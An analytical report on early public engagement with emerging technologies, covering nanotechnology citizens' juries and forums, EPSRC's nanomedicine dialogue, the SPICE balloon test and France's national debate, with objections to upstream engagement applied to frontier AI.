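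The forum considered how nanotechnology, together with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, might be used to enhance human abilities, for example by improving memory, increasing strength or extending life. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reports that 74 people took part at six sites, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. A forum brochure quoted in the Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* gives the number as 86.

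The organisers advertised in newspapers and online, then chose from the applicants to match the local population as closely as they could. The participants were still somewhat more liberal and better educated than Americans in general. Each received $500 on finishing, because the forum took a lot of time. Participants met at their own site for two weekends and joined nine two-hour online sessions with the other sites in between. They also had 61 pages of background material to read. An official from the Danish Board of Technology and the director of an American nanotechnology project checked drafts of this material for accuracy and balance.

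Each site wrote its own report. The organisers did not try to make all six agree, so it is informative that the reports overlapped so much:

| Sites | What their reports included |
|---|---|
| Six | Effective regulation; public information, including more deliberation |
| Five | Fair access to enhancements; treating disease before enhancing people; careful monitoring and international safety standards; public and private investment to maximise benefits |
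| Four | A formal role for ethicists; protection of privacy; the role of health insurance |
| Three | Terrorist or unexpected military uses; environmental damage; the right to refuse enhancement |

The sites were not fully independent, however, because their members had read the same material and spent 18 hours talking to each other online. The table also records how many reports covered each subject, not how strongly people felt about it.

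Participants answered the same questions before and after the forum. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of human enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent, a net change of about twelve people if all 74 answered. Michael Cobb, one of the researchers, said that participants had become "more worried and cautious about the prospective benefits", according to NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*. Participants' support for public research funding also fell but remained strong.

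Support for a government guarantee of access, if enhancements proved too expensive for the average American, rose from 57 to 63 per cent, a change of only four or five people. More participants also came to think that individuals should pay for most kinds of enhancement themselves. The two views are compatible if the guarantee is for people who cannot afford to pay, but turning them into a policy would take much more discussion.

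The clearest change was in the share of participants with no opinion on these technologies, which fell from 55 per cent before the forum to 3 per cent afterwards, according to Participedia. Most participants had therefore formed their views largely from what they read and heard during the forum. The researchers compared answers only before and after the whole process, so the change could have come from the background material, the experts or the discussion.

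### What did participants ask about?

Participants in several of these exercises generally approved of nanotechnology for curing disease or for some other clear public benefit, but were less happy about cosmetic uses or radical enhancement. Groups at five of the six American sites wanted to put treating disease ahead of enhancement. The British focus groups also liked the medical uses, but several participants doubted that companies would choose the most socially useful applications over the most profitable ones.

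This partly answers the earlier doubt about whether people can judge a technology's purpose without knowing its consequences. Participants could say which purposes they preferred, and why, without a reliable forecast. But they could not judge whether a particular product, such as the anti-wrinkle cream, was safe. The mothers who discussed the cream asked who had tested it, why the rules for cosmetics were weaker than those for drugs, and why companies could sell it before anyone understood its long-term effects.

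Participants also repeatedly discussed who would control nanotechnology. People in the focus groups thought that large companies would make the decisions and the public would remain uninformed. They brought up GM crops and other genetic technologies as examples without being prompted. At the museum, the scientists had no good answer when one participant asked who would be responsible, with scientists pursuing science, companies pursuing profit, and marketing departments selling whatever they are given.

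Participants did care about risk. Many people in the focus groups worried most that invisible particles might enter and damage the body. Participants at all six American sites wanted effective regulation, and those at five wanted careful safety monitoring. But participants seldom treated risk as only a matter of measurement. They also wanted to know who would look for harm, whether those people had an interest in finding none, and who would act on the results. Similar questions follow from Collingridge's work.

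### How far can these results be trusted?

The organisers may have encouraged some of these questions. Before NanoJury UK began, Greenpeace wanted to ask who was shaping nanotechnology and whom it would benefit. Wilsdon had argued in *See-through Science* that upstream engagement should raise these questions, and then helped to run the focus groups. Macnaghten later led a European project on nanotechnology and, Scientist Live reports, complained that work on nanotechnologies was moving ahead "with insufficient reflection on why they are being developed". The researchers may have been right, but their own concerns closely resembled those they found among the public.

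Some evidence suggests that the organisers did not create these concerns. The focus groups brought up genetic technologies themselves, and participants complained about their lack of influence in the opening discussion, before the researchers had introduced nanotechnology. Another team in the United States also found widespread concern about fair access. However, human enhancement raises obvious questions of fairness, and the background material covered its possible social effects. The experiments give good evidence that people will discuss purposes and control if organisers allow it, but weaker evidence that the wider public cares more about these than about safety.

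None of the samples can show what a whole population would have thought. The focus groups were made up of people already active in public life, the American participants had answered an advertisement, and the jury was small and only partly random. Kearnes and colleagues say they wanted to uncover possible issues, not to obtain a representative range of opinion, and that other researchers should test their findings on more varied groups. For their purpose, active and talkative participants were probably an advantage. An organiser who wanted to claim a public mandate would need a much more representative sample.

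Nanotechnology was also a very broad subject, with uses ranging from golf balls to sensors and cancer treatments. Several participants said they could not decide whether they were for or against something so varied. One suggested discussing its medical, military and manufacturing uses separately. Organisers could do this fairly easily, though they would have to guess which uses were going to matter.

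Finally, the results describe opinions at one moment. Some people in the focus groups changed their minds about a product within a week, after a little reading, and their views might have changed again after another year of research. This supports a warning in an openDemocracy essay that early engagement findings can become outdated as a technology develops. Participants' broader preferences, such as putting medicine before enhancement, may well last longer than their opinions of particular products, but none of these experiments tested this by bringing the same people back years later.

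## Did early engagement change any decisions?

Early public engagement has changed at least one decision about a new technology, but most exercises had no traceable effect. The clearest success came in 2008, when a British research council asked members of the public for advice before choosing which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund. Two other well-known cases, a cancelled British geoengineering experiment and a French national debate on nanotechnology, are much weaker evidence of public influence.

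Engagement can have four kinds of effect. It can alter a specific decision, such as whether an experiment goes ahead. It can shift research priorities. It can change an institution, for example by persuading a funder to take regular advice on social questions. Or it can affect only the people who take part, who may learn something or change their minds. This last effect is the easiest to achieve, but on its own it does not change the technology.

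### What happened to the first British recommendations?

The six British projects on nanotechnology had little visible influence on policy. In their final report for the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, Gavelin and colleagues found it very hard to link public concerns to any change in regulation. By 2007, only one institution had formally responded to a project's findings. About two years after presenting their recommendations, NanoJury UK's members were still waiting for a reply that a government nanotechnology group had promised them.

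The only reply came from the Environment Agency, which had been a partner in the exercise it was responding to. The agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* explains that the exercise was one of the four Nanodialogues, each with a different partner. Participants considered whether to use nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. Only one of their 12 recommendations dealt specifically with that use, so the agency received little advice on the question it had helped to set.

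Two research councils were also partners in a Nanodialogue, and Participedia lists a joint response from them. A formal response is better than none because participants can see what an institution accepts and why it rejects the rest, but it does not show that the institution did anything differently.

Gavelin and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the government organised the work. The Office of Science and Innovation provided most of the funding, but many recommendations concerned regulation, which was mainly the job of the environment department, Defra. Defra had no say in designing most of the projects. Civil servants were also short of time, and often assumed they could just read the final report. Some wanted a measure of public opinion, which a few small groups could not provide. In its two-year review of official commitments on nanotechnology, the Council for Science and Technology,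 which advised the government, also concluded that future projects needed better connections with policymakers.

Gavelin and colleagues argue that looking only for a link between a recommendation and a decision defines "policy impact" too narrowly. They think engagement more often works indirectly, by changing what officials and scientists pay attention to. Their interviews do show effects on participants. Nearly half of the scientists were surprised by how well members of the public could discuss nanotechnology, and one began to think harder about how to justify a line of research to outsiders. Eight of the eleven members of the public had talked about the subject with friends, family or colleagues.

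The objection is reasonable, because a change in an official's thinking may take years to affect policy and may leave no written record. But a claim of indirect influence is very hard to disprove. Involve, which produced the report, specialises in public engagement and had an interest in finding that it works. The interviews are good evidence that people learned something, but they do not show that any scientist changed their research.

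Some institutions changed during the same period. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, set up a Societal Issues Panel in 2006 and gave it the same weight as its panels on research opportunities and industry. The nanotechnology projects may have encouraged this, but British funders were already under pressure to listen to the public after the disputes over BSE and GM crops.

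### EPSRC's dialogue on nanotechnology for healthcare

In 2008, EPSRC planned a call for research proposals on nanotechnology in healthcare. *What the public think about nanomedicine* explains that there were far more possible applications than EPSRC could fund, so it had to concentrate on one or two areas. EPSRC had decided well before the call that the public would help choose them, according to *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog.

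Jones advised EPSRC on nanotechnology and sat on the steering committee for the dialogue. His account, *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), describes how researchers, clinicians and companies helped produce a list of six possible applications for the public to discuss. The list gave participants something more specific to consider than nanotechnology as a whole. Jones writes that the subject's breadth had sometimes made it hard for earlier exercises to stay focused, and that some people found the resulting recommendations too general.

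EPSRC hired a consultancy to hold a series of workshops, whose participants included people in London and Sheffield. *Public Dialogue Review* (Doubleday and Teubner, 2012) compared six research council dialogues, including this one, and found that a workshop typically had about 20 participants, whom the organisers recruited to be broadly representative of the area.

Participants strongly supported spending public money on medical nanotechnology. They did not want scientists to be so careful that the field stagnated. Jones reports a clear order of preference among the six applications:

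- Preventing disease and diagnosing it early came first.
- Delivering drugs more precisely to treat serious diseases came second.
- "Theranostics", which combines diagnosis and treatment in one automatic device, caused the most concern.

A theranostic device might sit inside a patient, measure chemical levels and adjust the treatment by itself. The idea excited scientists, but participants thought it gave too much control to a gadget. They preferred technologies that helped people manage their own health. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reports that participants were also lukewarm about using nanotechnology to discover new drugs, because they expected pharmaceutical companies to benefit most.

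EPSRC announced the £15 million call in June 2008. It asked for proposals on devices that detect disease early and on better ways to deliver drugs to hard-to-reach tissue, the two areas the public had rated highest. The call left out theranostics and drug discovery.

Corbyn's article presented this as the public stopping research. Blackwell, a senior manager for nanotechnology at EPSRC, objected a week later in a letter printed as *Hang on a nanosecond!* (2008). He pointed out that EPSRC had set priorities for only one call, and that scientists could still apply for theranostics funding through its ordinary schemes. He and Jones both stressed that the council had also taken advice from researchers and from the people likely to use the technology.

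Jones's earlier blog post had mentioned drug delivery and rapid diagnosis as possible areas for the call, so public support for these two may only have confirmed a choice that EPSRC would have made anyway. The omission of theranostics is better evidence of influence, because participants disagreed with scientists who were enthusiastic about it, and the council's decision matched the participants' view. Jones said that the workshops had given EPSRC "something to think about which was not obvious". Nobody can know what the council would have done without them, but they probably made a difference.

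Davies, Kearnes and Macnaghten (2010), in *Nanotechnology and Public Engagement*, similarly judged that the dialogue "clearly shaped research priorities" and that such direct results were unusual. Jones knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined funding.

There is less evidence about the research that followed. Jack Stilgoe, then at Demos, told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the funded projects looked. EPSRC planned to tell applicants and reviewers about participants' hopes and concerns. The grant announcement republished by Nanowerk (2009) claims that the programme took account of these concerns. But this is the funder's own description, and it does not compare the funded projects with those EPSRC would otherwise have supported.

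The reasons behind the ranking may have been more useful than the ranking itself. Doubleday and Teubner report that Council staff told the dialogue's evaluators they had learned more from the reasons. A preference for devices that leave patients in control can help a funder judge many applications that nobody has yet proposed, while a ranking of six applications is little help in judging a seventh.

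### The SPICE balloon test

In 2010, the Natural Environment Research Council held a public dialogue on geoengineering, which is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to counteract global warming. According to Doubleday and Teubner, participants supported research conditionally and wanted it to proceed in small stages so that scientists could still stop a project. While discussing the alternatives, they also came to think that cutting emissions was more important.

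A British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) soon raised these questions in practice. Its researchers wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They planned an engineering test in which a balloon, tethered about a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk, would hold up a hose that sprayed a small amount of water. The water could not have affected the climate, but critics saw the test as a step towards a technology that could.

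EPSRC, one of the project's funders, made the test subject to a stage gate. This is a review that a project must pass before it can begin its next phase. Companies often use stage gates to stop weak products before they have spent too much on them. In June 2011, an independent panel that included natural and social scientists assessed the test against five criteria:

- The team had identified the risks, and could manage them to an acceptable level.
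- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
- The team had described possible future applications and their effects, and had arranged to review them as knowledge improved.
- The team had a way of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel was broadly satisfied with the test's safety and legality, but wanted more work on the other three criteria. EPSRC postponed the test in September 2011 so that this work could be done. Meanwhile, environmental groups, led by the campaign organisation ETC Group, were calling for the test to be cancelled.

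Researchers at Cardiff University held public workshops on the project in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Almost all the participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, though very few were comfortable with its eventual purpose, putting reflective particles in the stratosphere.

In May 2012, Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, announced that the team had cancelled the test. His main reasons were that there were no agreed rules for geoengineering experiments outside the laboratory, and that two people involved in the project had applied for a patent on similar technology, which created a potential conflict of interest. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

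Most of the workshop participants would have allowed the balloon to fly, so public engagement was not what stopped it. The stage gate had a clearer effect. It delayed the test and made the team answer questions about the technology's future use that an ordinary safety review would not have covered. The delay also left time for the patent to become an issue before the test. Uninvited campaigners added to the pressure, though it is hard to say how much they affected the outcome.

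SPICE probably had a longer-lasting effect on the funder. Doubleday and Teubner note that EPSRC was developing a policy on responsible innovation by mid-2012. In 2013 it adopted a framework that asks researchers to anticipate the effects of their work and involve other people in discussing them. Some of the social scientists who worked on the SPICE review helped develop this approach. The framework may well have affected more research than the balloon test would have, though researchers may take little notice of a framework their funder adopts.

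### The French national debate

France consulted the public on a much larger scale. Several ministries asked the National Commission for Public Debate, an independent body that mostly organises discussions of large construction projects, to hold a debate on the development and regulation of nanotechnology. The debate ran from October 2009 to February 2010, with 17 public meetings planned in different towns and a website for questions and comments. Companies, campaign groups and research bodies could also submit written statements.

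The meetings were open to everyone rather than to a small group chosen to mirror the population, so the organisers had no control over who came. At several meetings, protesters chanted and made enough noise to prevent discussion. The best-known protest group was Pièces et main d'œuvre, from Grenoble, a centre of French nanotechnology research. Its members argued that the government had already decided to develop nanotechnology and was using the debate to make people accept it. The organisers abandoned some meetings, and restricted access to later ones while broadcasting them online.

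The protesters were at least partly right about the timing. In 2009, before the debate began, the government had launched Nano-INNOV, a nanotechnology programme with about €70 million of funding. Participants could still discuss how to regulate products, but it was too late for them to decide whether France should make this investment. However, shouting down meetings prevented other people from raising the same objection, which made it harder to learn how widely the public shared it.

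The government took well over a year after the debate to publish its formal response. The main regulatory measure that followed was a compulsory register. Since 2013, companies have had to declare the nanomaterials that they make, import or distribute in France. The register did not originate in the debate, because an environmental law of August 2009 had already committed the government to compulsory declaration, in the same article that called for a public debate. The debate may have helped to keep the plan from being dropped or influenced its details.

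### What did the effective cases share?

The strength of the evidence varies with the kind of effect:

| Case | Specific decision | Research priorities | Institutions | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six early British projects | No clear link by 2007 | No clear link | One formal response by 2007, and a later joint response | Good evidence of learning |
| EPSRC healthcare dialogue | Probable influence, strongest on theranostics | Shaped the topics of one £15 million call; effect on the projects unknown | Staff valued participants' reasoning | At least one scientist began to give patients' views more weight |
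| SPICE | Stage gate delayed the test; workshops did not cause its cancellation | No clear effect | Probably contributed to a new EPSRC framework | Participants distinguished the test from its eventual use |
| French national debate | Register already planned | Major funding already committed | Slow formal response | Disruption limited discussion |

EPSRC's healthcare dialogue had three advantages that most of the early British projects lacked. It was held to decide how to narrow a particular funding call. EPSRC controlled the money, so it could act on the result. The workshops also took place before a definite date, when EPSRC would publish the call and scientists would start writing proposals.

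The SPICE review had the same advantages. It concerned one balloon test, EPSRC could withhold permission, and nobody could launch the balloon until the review was complete. The French debate, by contrast, covered almost every use of nanotechnology, involved several ministries, and came after the government had made some of its largest commitments.

NanoJury UK met at an early stage of nanotechnology, but its members gave their recommendations to a group of departments that had no particular decision to apply them to. EPSRC consulted people three years later and probably had more effect, because it had not yet published its funding call. This difference fits Collingridge's emphasis on whether people can still correct a decision.

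Jones reached a similar conclusion in another blog post, *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. He argues that engagement can affect policy only if organisers choose the subject carefully and the sponsor has the commitment and capacity to use the results. He based this partly on the EPSRC case, so it is not independent confirmation.

Doubleday and Teubner compared six research council dialogues and found that all of them had some effect, on anything from a single funding call to a council's general strategy. If a dialogue was run well, the choice of method mattered less than the organisation around it. They emphasise five conditions: careful planning and timing, support from senior staff, decision-makers who attend in person, good oversight, and an organisation able to learn from the results. Money does not appear to have been decisive. A citizens' forum on environmental change with a budget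 of £30,000 influenced a funding call, while a dialogue on synthetic biology cost £334,000.

The reviewers also describe the involvement of decision-makers as a necessary condition for influence. Their evidence cannot quite show this, because they counted all six dialogues as having had an effect and so had no failures to compare them with. The research councils had commissioned both the dialogues and the review, and much of the evidence came from evaluations and the councils' own staff. A year earlier, Sciencewise-ERC's *Future of Science Governance* (2011) had found the effect of public dialogues on the institutions that commissioned them "unclear".

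The three main cases are too few to prove that a named decision, a capable owner and a firm date are either necessary or sufficient for engagement to change a decision. The EPSRC dialogue is the only case in which the public probably changed one. SPICE met all three conditions, but the team cancelled a test that the workshop participants would have allowed. The French debate met none of them fully, but it also had a far broader subject and determined opponents, either of which could explain why it achieved so little.

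The conditions may also be partly a sign that the funder was already willing to listen. A funder that sincerely wants advice will probably tell people which decision it faces and consult them in time, while one that mainly wants to look open has less reason to do so. If so, much of the public's influence on decisions comes from that willingness, and an unwilling institution would not become responsive just by naming a decision and setting a date. The conditions are still useful to participants, who can check them before agreeing to take part, whereas sincerity is difficult to check.

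Tying engagement to a particular decision also narrows the question participants can influence. The people in EPSRC's workshops could say which of six medical uses they preferred, but not whether the £15 million should go to nanotechnology at all. EPSRC had made nanotechnology one of its main strategies in 2006, according to Nanowerk, and the healthcare call was part of a £50 million programme described in *Special deliveries get smaller* (Corbyn, 2008). The workshops came too late to influence that strategy, though they were early enough to influence the call. To get the public's view on both, a council would have had to hold another consultation at least two years earlier.

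## What are the objections to engaging the public early?

Critics have five main objections to early public engagement: participants have nothing real to judge, organisers pass off speculation as fact, the discussion creates or divides opinion, its true purpose is to win acceptance, and "upstream" is a misleading way to describe innovation. Most of these objections arose over nanotechnology, which few people had heard of when the engagement experiments began. People already use frontier AI widely, but many of its possible effects are still hypothetical, so an objection can be weak for one question about AI and strong for another.

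### Participants have nothing real to judge

Singh complains in *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement* that the members of NanoJury UK had to discuss nanotechnology in isolation from their everyday concerns. People consulted about a new bus route can think about their own journey to work, but the jurors had no similar experience to draw on.

Organisers who ask the public for an opinion on a new technology will usually get one, even if people know little about it. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, an American research programme, reports a survey in which over 80 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet more than 90 per cent gave an opinion on whether its benefits would outweigh its risks.

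Rather than waiting, Singh proposes a "co-inquiry", in which specialists and local people begin with whatever the local people want to change and continue for as long as they remain interested. He describes a similar exercise on climate change, which led to the conclusion that people could tackle it only by also dealing with local problems, such as feelings of powerlessness and a lack of places to meet. A co-inquiry would keep the discussion close to everyday life, but it might never reach the technology. Calderdale residents would probably not have chosen to discuss nanoparticles, so a research council deciding whether to fund work on them would have learned little.

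Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden answer this objection by suggesting that early participants be asked about values as well as risks, an approach that partly worked in the British and American experiments. The objection is therefore a good reason not to ask an early jury whether a product is safe, but a weaker reason not to ask it what purposes public money should serve.

People have much more experience of AI. OpenAI alone had about 400 million regular users by early 2025, according to an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Without an expert's help, someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can judge whether the time it saves is worth the mistakes it makes, and a teacher can describe what it has done to homework.

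However, people experience only some of AI's effects directly. A job applicant may not know that software rejected their application, and nobody can tell from personal experience whether AI is reducing employment across a country. Experience can also mislead. People who have used only a question-answering chatbot may underestimate a system that carries out long tasks without supervision, or assume it will fail in the same ways. The public can judge plenty about the AI they already use, but much less about capabilities that only developers have seen.

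### Organisers pass off speculation as fact

The philosopher of science Nordmann (2007) objects in *If and Then* that early debates about technology often turn a guess into a certainty within a single sentence. A speaker begins with something that might happen, such as a direct link between brains and machines, and ends with a problem that seems to need attention now, such as how to protect people's thoughts from being read. The speaker has dropped the "if", and anyone who responds to the problem has accepted that the technology is coming.

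Nordmann gives an example from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. In 2002 patients could transmit 2 bits a minute, and a few years later they could transmit 40 bits, or about five letters. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that similar progress might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that selecting letters by concentrating is a different activity from transmitting a thought, so no existing trend led from one to the other.

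Nordmann thinks such speculation is harmful because ethical concern is scarce. He argues that while ethicists debated mind-reading machines, they paid too little attention to deep brain stimulation. Doctors were already using implanted electrodes to control tremors, and the electrodes could also alter patients' moods. He makes a similar complaint about upstream engagement, which Miller and Wilsdon had recommended as a response to human enhancement. He says they should first have recommended finding out which new capabilities people might actually face.

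The 2008 American citizens' forum on human enhancement is open to the same criticism, because it spent much of its time on a future that has not arrived. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon) discusses surveys from a few years before the forum that asked about nanotechnology and mental enhancement, and points out that nanotechnology has not developed in that direction. The broader preferences that the forum's participants expressed may still be useful.

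Nordmann accepts public discussion of imagined technologies because it can help people reflect on who they are and what they want, provided nobody treats it as a forecast. For decisions, he would replace the question "what will the future bring?" with "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" Participants could then examine how credible the promise is, whether it addresses a problem people recognise, and why funders are paying for it. Grunwald, who also writes about the ethics of nanotechnology, similarly accepts some speculation if people make clear what kind of knowledge it is.

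AI is an awkward case for Nordmann's argument. One of his examples of misplaced concern was the call to adapt criminal law to increasingly independent machines. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. Nordmann was right that something isn't likely just because we can't rule it out. But machines that act on their own behalf or their owners' are now much more than a thought experiment, and a public body that had refused to discuss them in 2007 would have missed something important.

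Nordmann says that a vision is worth examining if it justifies research that somebody is already funding. Developers openly seek more general and independent AI and spend heavily on it, so their plans pass this test even if they never succeed. Participants can question those plans without deciding whether the forecasts behind them are right.

#### Limiting the speculation

Lazar defends "anticipatory ethics", the practice of identifying a technology's ethical problems before they occur in order to shape the technology. He would limit this work to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within that range, he asks which hazards and opportunities would follow if a system gained a particular capability and people deployed it in a world much like today's, without trying to predict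 how everything will turn out.

Lazar's main example is AI agents, systems that complete complicated tasks without direct human supervision. They might remain too unreliable for most work, become as good as a competent person at using a computer, or become much better. Without knowing which will happen, Lazar can still point out that a few large companies control the platforms on which agents would operate, so agents could concentrate power further. Organisers of a citizens' jury could present the same three possibilities and ask jurors what rules they would want in each.

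Lazar gives four conditions that make this kind of work especially worthwhile:

- The technology is advancing rapidly.
- Little time may pass between a research discovery and its widespread use.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

He argues that AI meets all four, though he accepts that the second is disputed because businesses are often slow to adopt new technology. He thinks the fourth distinguishes AI from nanotechnology, since ethicists can help design how an AI system behaves but could do little more than advise on whether nanotechnology research should go ahead.

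Lazar argues that anticipation works, citing research on algorithms that discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. He believes that because researchers exposed the problem early and developed ways to reduce it, the harm has been smaller than the literature might have led people to fear. This is plausible, but he offers no comparison to show whether the warnings reduced the harm or the original fears were too high.

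He also rejects the idea that concern for the future must take attention from the present, and says that whether it does is an empirical question. Nordmann's view is more convincing inside a citizens' jury, where time is limited and any hour spent on a remote possibility leaves jurors less time for products already in the shops.

Rahwan and his two colleagues propose replacing some of the guesswork with experiments that put people in controlled simulations of a future technology, vary one feature at a time, and measure what the participants think and do. In the simplest studies, people read a description. More elaborate ones use virtual reality, or a "Wizard of Oz" method in which a hidden person controls a chatbot or robot that seems to act by itself. In their research on driverless cars, they found that people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but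 as buyers preferred cars that would protect the passengers. An organiser who consulted people only as citizens or only as customers would miss this conflict.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* gives three reasons why experiments that simulate future technologies may not predict how people later behave. Participants may be poor at imagining how they will feel, the real technology may differ from the simulation, and society may change before it arrives. Immersive methods help mainly with the first problem, and they may also lead participants towards the experimenters' idea of the future. The paper therefore recommends studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, and effects that appear soon after people start using them. For AI, it suggests studying particular applications, such as automated medical triage, and advises against experiments on scenarios in which AI transforms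 civilisation.

Some of this research has proved useful. About a decade ago, researchers tested how people behaved towards independent software agents in games that rewarded cooperation. People cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. This finding became relevant within a few years, when many people were interacting with conversational AI. But a careful method does not guarantee a relevant topic. The nanotechnology surveys relied on similar speculation, about a future that did not happen.

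Neither reply fully covers the largest claims about AI. Lazar suspects that even AI capable of transforming every part of society is within his horizon, because he thinks it will probably resemble existing systems and come from the companies now leading the field. But he acknowledges that reasonable experts disagree. A jury discussing an automated triage system can have a fair idea of what it would be like, but if the subject is a machine far more intelligent than any human, organisers would do better to follow Nordmann and ask why developers should be allowed to pursue it, and under whose control.

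### Discussion creates or divides opinion

Some officials and scientists fear that early engagement will start the controversy it is meant to prevent. In an interview for Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon's *Moving engagement upstream*, a government official or regulator warned that the media might seize on a public dialogue about nanotechnology and make it alarmist. The dispute over GM crops was still recent, and the government did not want another. If most people have never thought about a technology, it can seem unwise to invite them to list its dangers.

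A more optimistic theory, called the familiarity hypothesis, was that the public would become more favourable to nanotechnology as they learned about it. Some commentators inferred this from polls showing that people who said they knew a lot about the technology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks.

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this theory on about 1,850 adults in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008). They gave some participants balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits, gave others none, and compared their answers. They also measured participants' general values, such as whether they preferred individual freedom to collective responsibility and how far they accepted differences in rank and status.

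Reading the same balanced information about nanotechnology divided people by their values and did not make them more favourable as a group. Those with individualistic and hierarchical values thought better of nanotechnology than similar people who had received no information, while those with egalitarian and communitarian values thought worse of it.

The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, also explains the earlier polls in its summary. People who already liked technology were more likely to have read about nanotechnology, and more likely to support it, because of that outlook. Teaching everyone else the same facts would not make them equally enthusiastic.

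This is strong evidence that balanced information does not automatically produce agreement. It is much weaker evidence against deliberation, because Kahan's participants read a short account on their own and could not question a witness, hear a neighbour's view, or return to the subject a week later. Deliberation might reduce the division or make it worse, and this experiment cannot show which.

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies reports that a later study from the same programme examined how the framing of a message can increase or reduce this kind of division. If framing matters, organisers have some control over the result. Before a jury meets, they could check whether people with different values all find the background material balanced. They could also record whether participants' views diverge along existing divisions during the discussion, which few of the early experiments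 were designed to detect.

A few small groups are also unlikely to set off a national controversy. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon note that public alarm usually builds up through several causes, such as accidents, disputes between scientists, media coverage and campaigning. They mention activists who undressed in the window of a Chicago clothes shop to protest against its stain-resistant "nanopants". That protest probably attracted more attention than any focus group. But they admit that researchers knew very little about how far dialogue itself increases or reduces people's sense of risk.

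Another objection is that early discussions may produce more disagreement than late ones, because participants are debating what kind of society they want as well as whether a product is safe. This counts against early engagement only if the aim is agreement. If people want different futures, a government is better off knowing that before it commits itself.

People already have opinions about AI from using it, from their work and from the news, so it is too late to worry about introducing them to the subject. Without consultation, they would still interpret information about AI through their values, and companies, campaigners and the media would supply that information. The risk of division is greater with unfamiliar capabilities, because participants have little experience against which to check their first impressions. Organisers should therefore be more careful with their material in those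 cases, and should report disagreements instead of pressing for a consensus.

### Its real purpose is to win acceptance

Beth Lawrence makes the most hostile criticism, in an article for Corporate Watch, a British research group critical of corporate power. Lawrence argues that upstream engagement is a form of public relations, like the social responsibility programmes companies use to improve their image. In this view, it lets the people who want a technology discover what the public fears, and then present the technology in a way that avoids those fears. The wider public also becomes more willing to accept the result because it believes that somebody has been consulted.

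Lawrence thinks organisers also exclude unwelcome answers in advance. Her example is the 2010 British public dialogue on geoengineering, held to find out how future research should be directed, conducted and communicated. She argues that participants had no real opportunity to say that the research should not happen at all. If she is right, their conditional support is weak evidence of consent, because they were choosing between ways of going ahead.

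This suspicion had some basis. Singh noticed that a leading British university was advertising for a public engagement officer whose duties included "public relations on behalf of stem-cell researchers". A campaigner told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that many scientists seemed to expect that a dialogue would end with the public agreeing with them and that they could then carry on as before. French protesters later made a similar accusation about their government's debate on nanotechnology.

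Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon draw on earlier research on participation to distinguish three reasons for supporting public dialogue: citizens have a right to influence decisions that affect them, dialogue makes decisions better, and dialogue makes decisions easier to accept. Lawrence's criticism applies to the third. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon also identify a subtler version of the problem. Scientists used to attribute public opposition to ignorance and tried to overcome it with education. If they now attribute it to a lack of engagement and try to overcome it with dialogue, they still assume that the public is the side that needs to change.

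The experiments' results do not fit the accusation very well. Participants in the American forum and the British focus groups became more cautious, so if the organisers were trying to persuade them, they failed. EPSRC also left theranostics out of its funding call, which suggests that a sponsor can accept an unwelcome answer.

Lawrence's evidence that sponsors misuse public engagement is also limited. She suggests that a company might stop advertising a product's nanotechnology and mention it only in the list of ingredients, but she does not name a company that did so because of a public dialogue. She also does not show that people become more accepting when they merely hear about an engagement exercise. Her argument is more useful as a warning about what sponsors could do.

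She also objects that engagement usually happens too late, since the nanotechnology industry was already booming in 2005, and that when it does happen early, participants know so little that they have to trust the experts. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but it emphasises who has the knowledge rather than whether it exists. She prefers direct resistance, moratoriums and technologies that communities control themselves. These would avoid the sponsor's influence but would not show what the wider public thinks.

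Frontier AI gives sponsors a stronger commercial motive, because a developer that pays for a public dialogue also learns what its customers would like and what might put them off. The developer may also know things about an unreleased model that nobody else does, so participants may have to rely on its experts even if they use its existing products every day. Waiting does not remove either problem. Organisers can reduce both by having someone independent choose the witnesses, publishing the sponsor's reply to each recommendation, and telling participants at the start whether the sponsor will consider "no" as an answer. If it won't, the sponsor should describe the exercise as market research.

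### Innovation has no single early point

The word "upstream" suggests that technology flows in one direction, from the laboratory to the market to the public. Many people who use the term know this is wrong. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon explain that technology and society shape each other throughout, and that a technology could develop along many different paths. One of their interviewees suggested speaking of a technology's "interaction" with society instead of its "impact", since "impact" implies that the technology arrives complete and society merely absorbs it.

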